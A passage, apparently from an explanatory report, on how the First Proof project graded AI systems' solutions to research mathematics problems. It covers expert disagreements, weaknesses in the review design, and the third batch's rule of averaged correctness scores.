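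Some experts asked where minor revisions ended and major ones began. The editors answered that a mathematical error or gap needed only minor revisions if the expert was so confident a competent mathematician could repair it that nobody would need to check the repair. They also ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution could not fall below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. These answers clarified the line between pass and fail without suggesting a grade for any solution, which is how a reviewer should help raters.

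The editors' summaries describe two clear disagreements. On one solution to the first problem, one expert recommended "minor revisions" and another rated it "essentially flawless". Both thought the mathematics was correct and complained only about the explanation, so they differed about how much the writing should count. On a solution to the eighth problem, the experts debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The experts thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but agreed that one would take substantial work.

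The editors chose the lower grade both times. Neither decision affected the number of passes, because the first split was between two passing grades and the second between two failing ones. The experts' agreement on the rest is impressive for such difficult material, but their judgments were not fully independent. They were in the same building, could ask each other questions and, at least on the eighth problem, debated the grade.

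The design has other weaknesses. The editors settled conflicts and made the final decisions, but they were not blind because they held the key to the systems' identities. OpenAI and Anthropic had both donated to the project, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was one of the four systems. Abouzaid and colleagues state that these donations do not pay the editors or the board of directors. One of the experts who graded a solution to the second problem had evidently contributed the problem, since they complained that the solution did not cite their own paper. Someone who wrote the problem and its official solution is well qualified to find errors but is hardly an independent judge of a different approach.

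Publishing the reports makes up for some of this. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026), the host's announcement, promised in advance that the reports and the editors' reasoning would appear online, and they did. Readers can check whether a verdict follows from the reports and see how much depends on the pass mark. The number of solved problems would fall from seven to three if only "essentially flawless" solutions counted, and rise to nine if solutions rated "major revisions" also counted. A second group of editors could also re-decide every case from the same reports without knowing the systems' names.

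### Separate scores in the third batch

The project changed its grading in October 2026. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes how about 30 experts graded anonymized solutions, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Under this system, the experts who disagreed about the first problem could both have given full marks for correctness and recorded their complaints in another score.

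In First Proof (2026), wrong solutions could now receive negative scores, while a system that submitted nothing got zero. The change was meant to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. It also reflects the effort a person spends reading a wrong proof.

A numerical rule replaced the single editorial grade for deciding whether a solution was correct. Two or three experts rated each solution's correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A solution passed if its average was at least 0.5, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). By this rule, the ProofCouncil system solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize none. These results are not directly comparable with those from the second batch, because both the problems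 and the scoring changed.

The new rule is stricter than a majority vote. If two experts give a proof 1 and a third gives it −1, the average is 0.33 and the proof fails. It would pass only if the third score were at least −0.5. This strictness suits mathematics, where one person may find a fatal error that two others missed. But that person can also be wrong. In the second batch, an expert flagged a step as unclear when it followed directly from a textbook formula. A referee should therefore check the alleged error before a single low score fails a proof.
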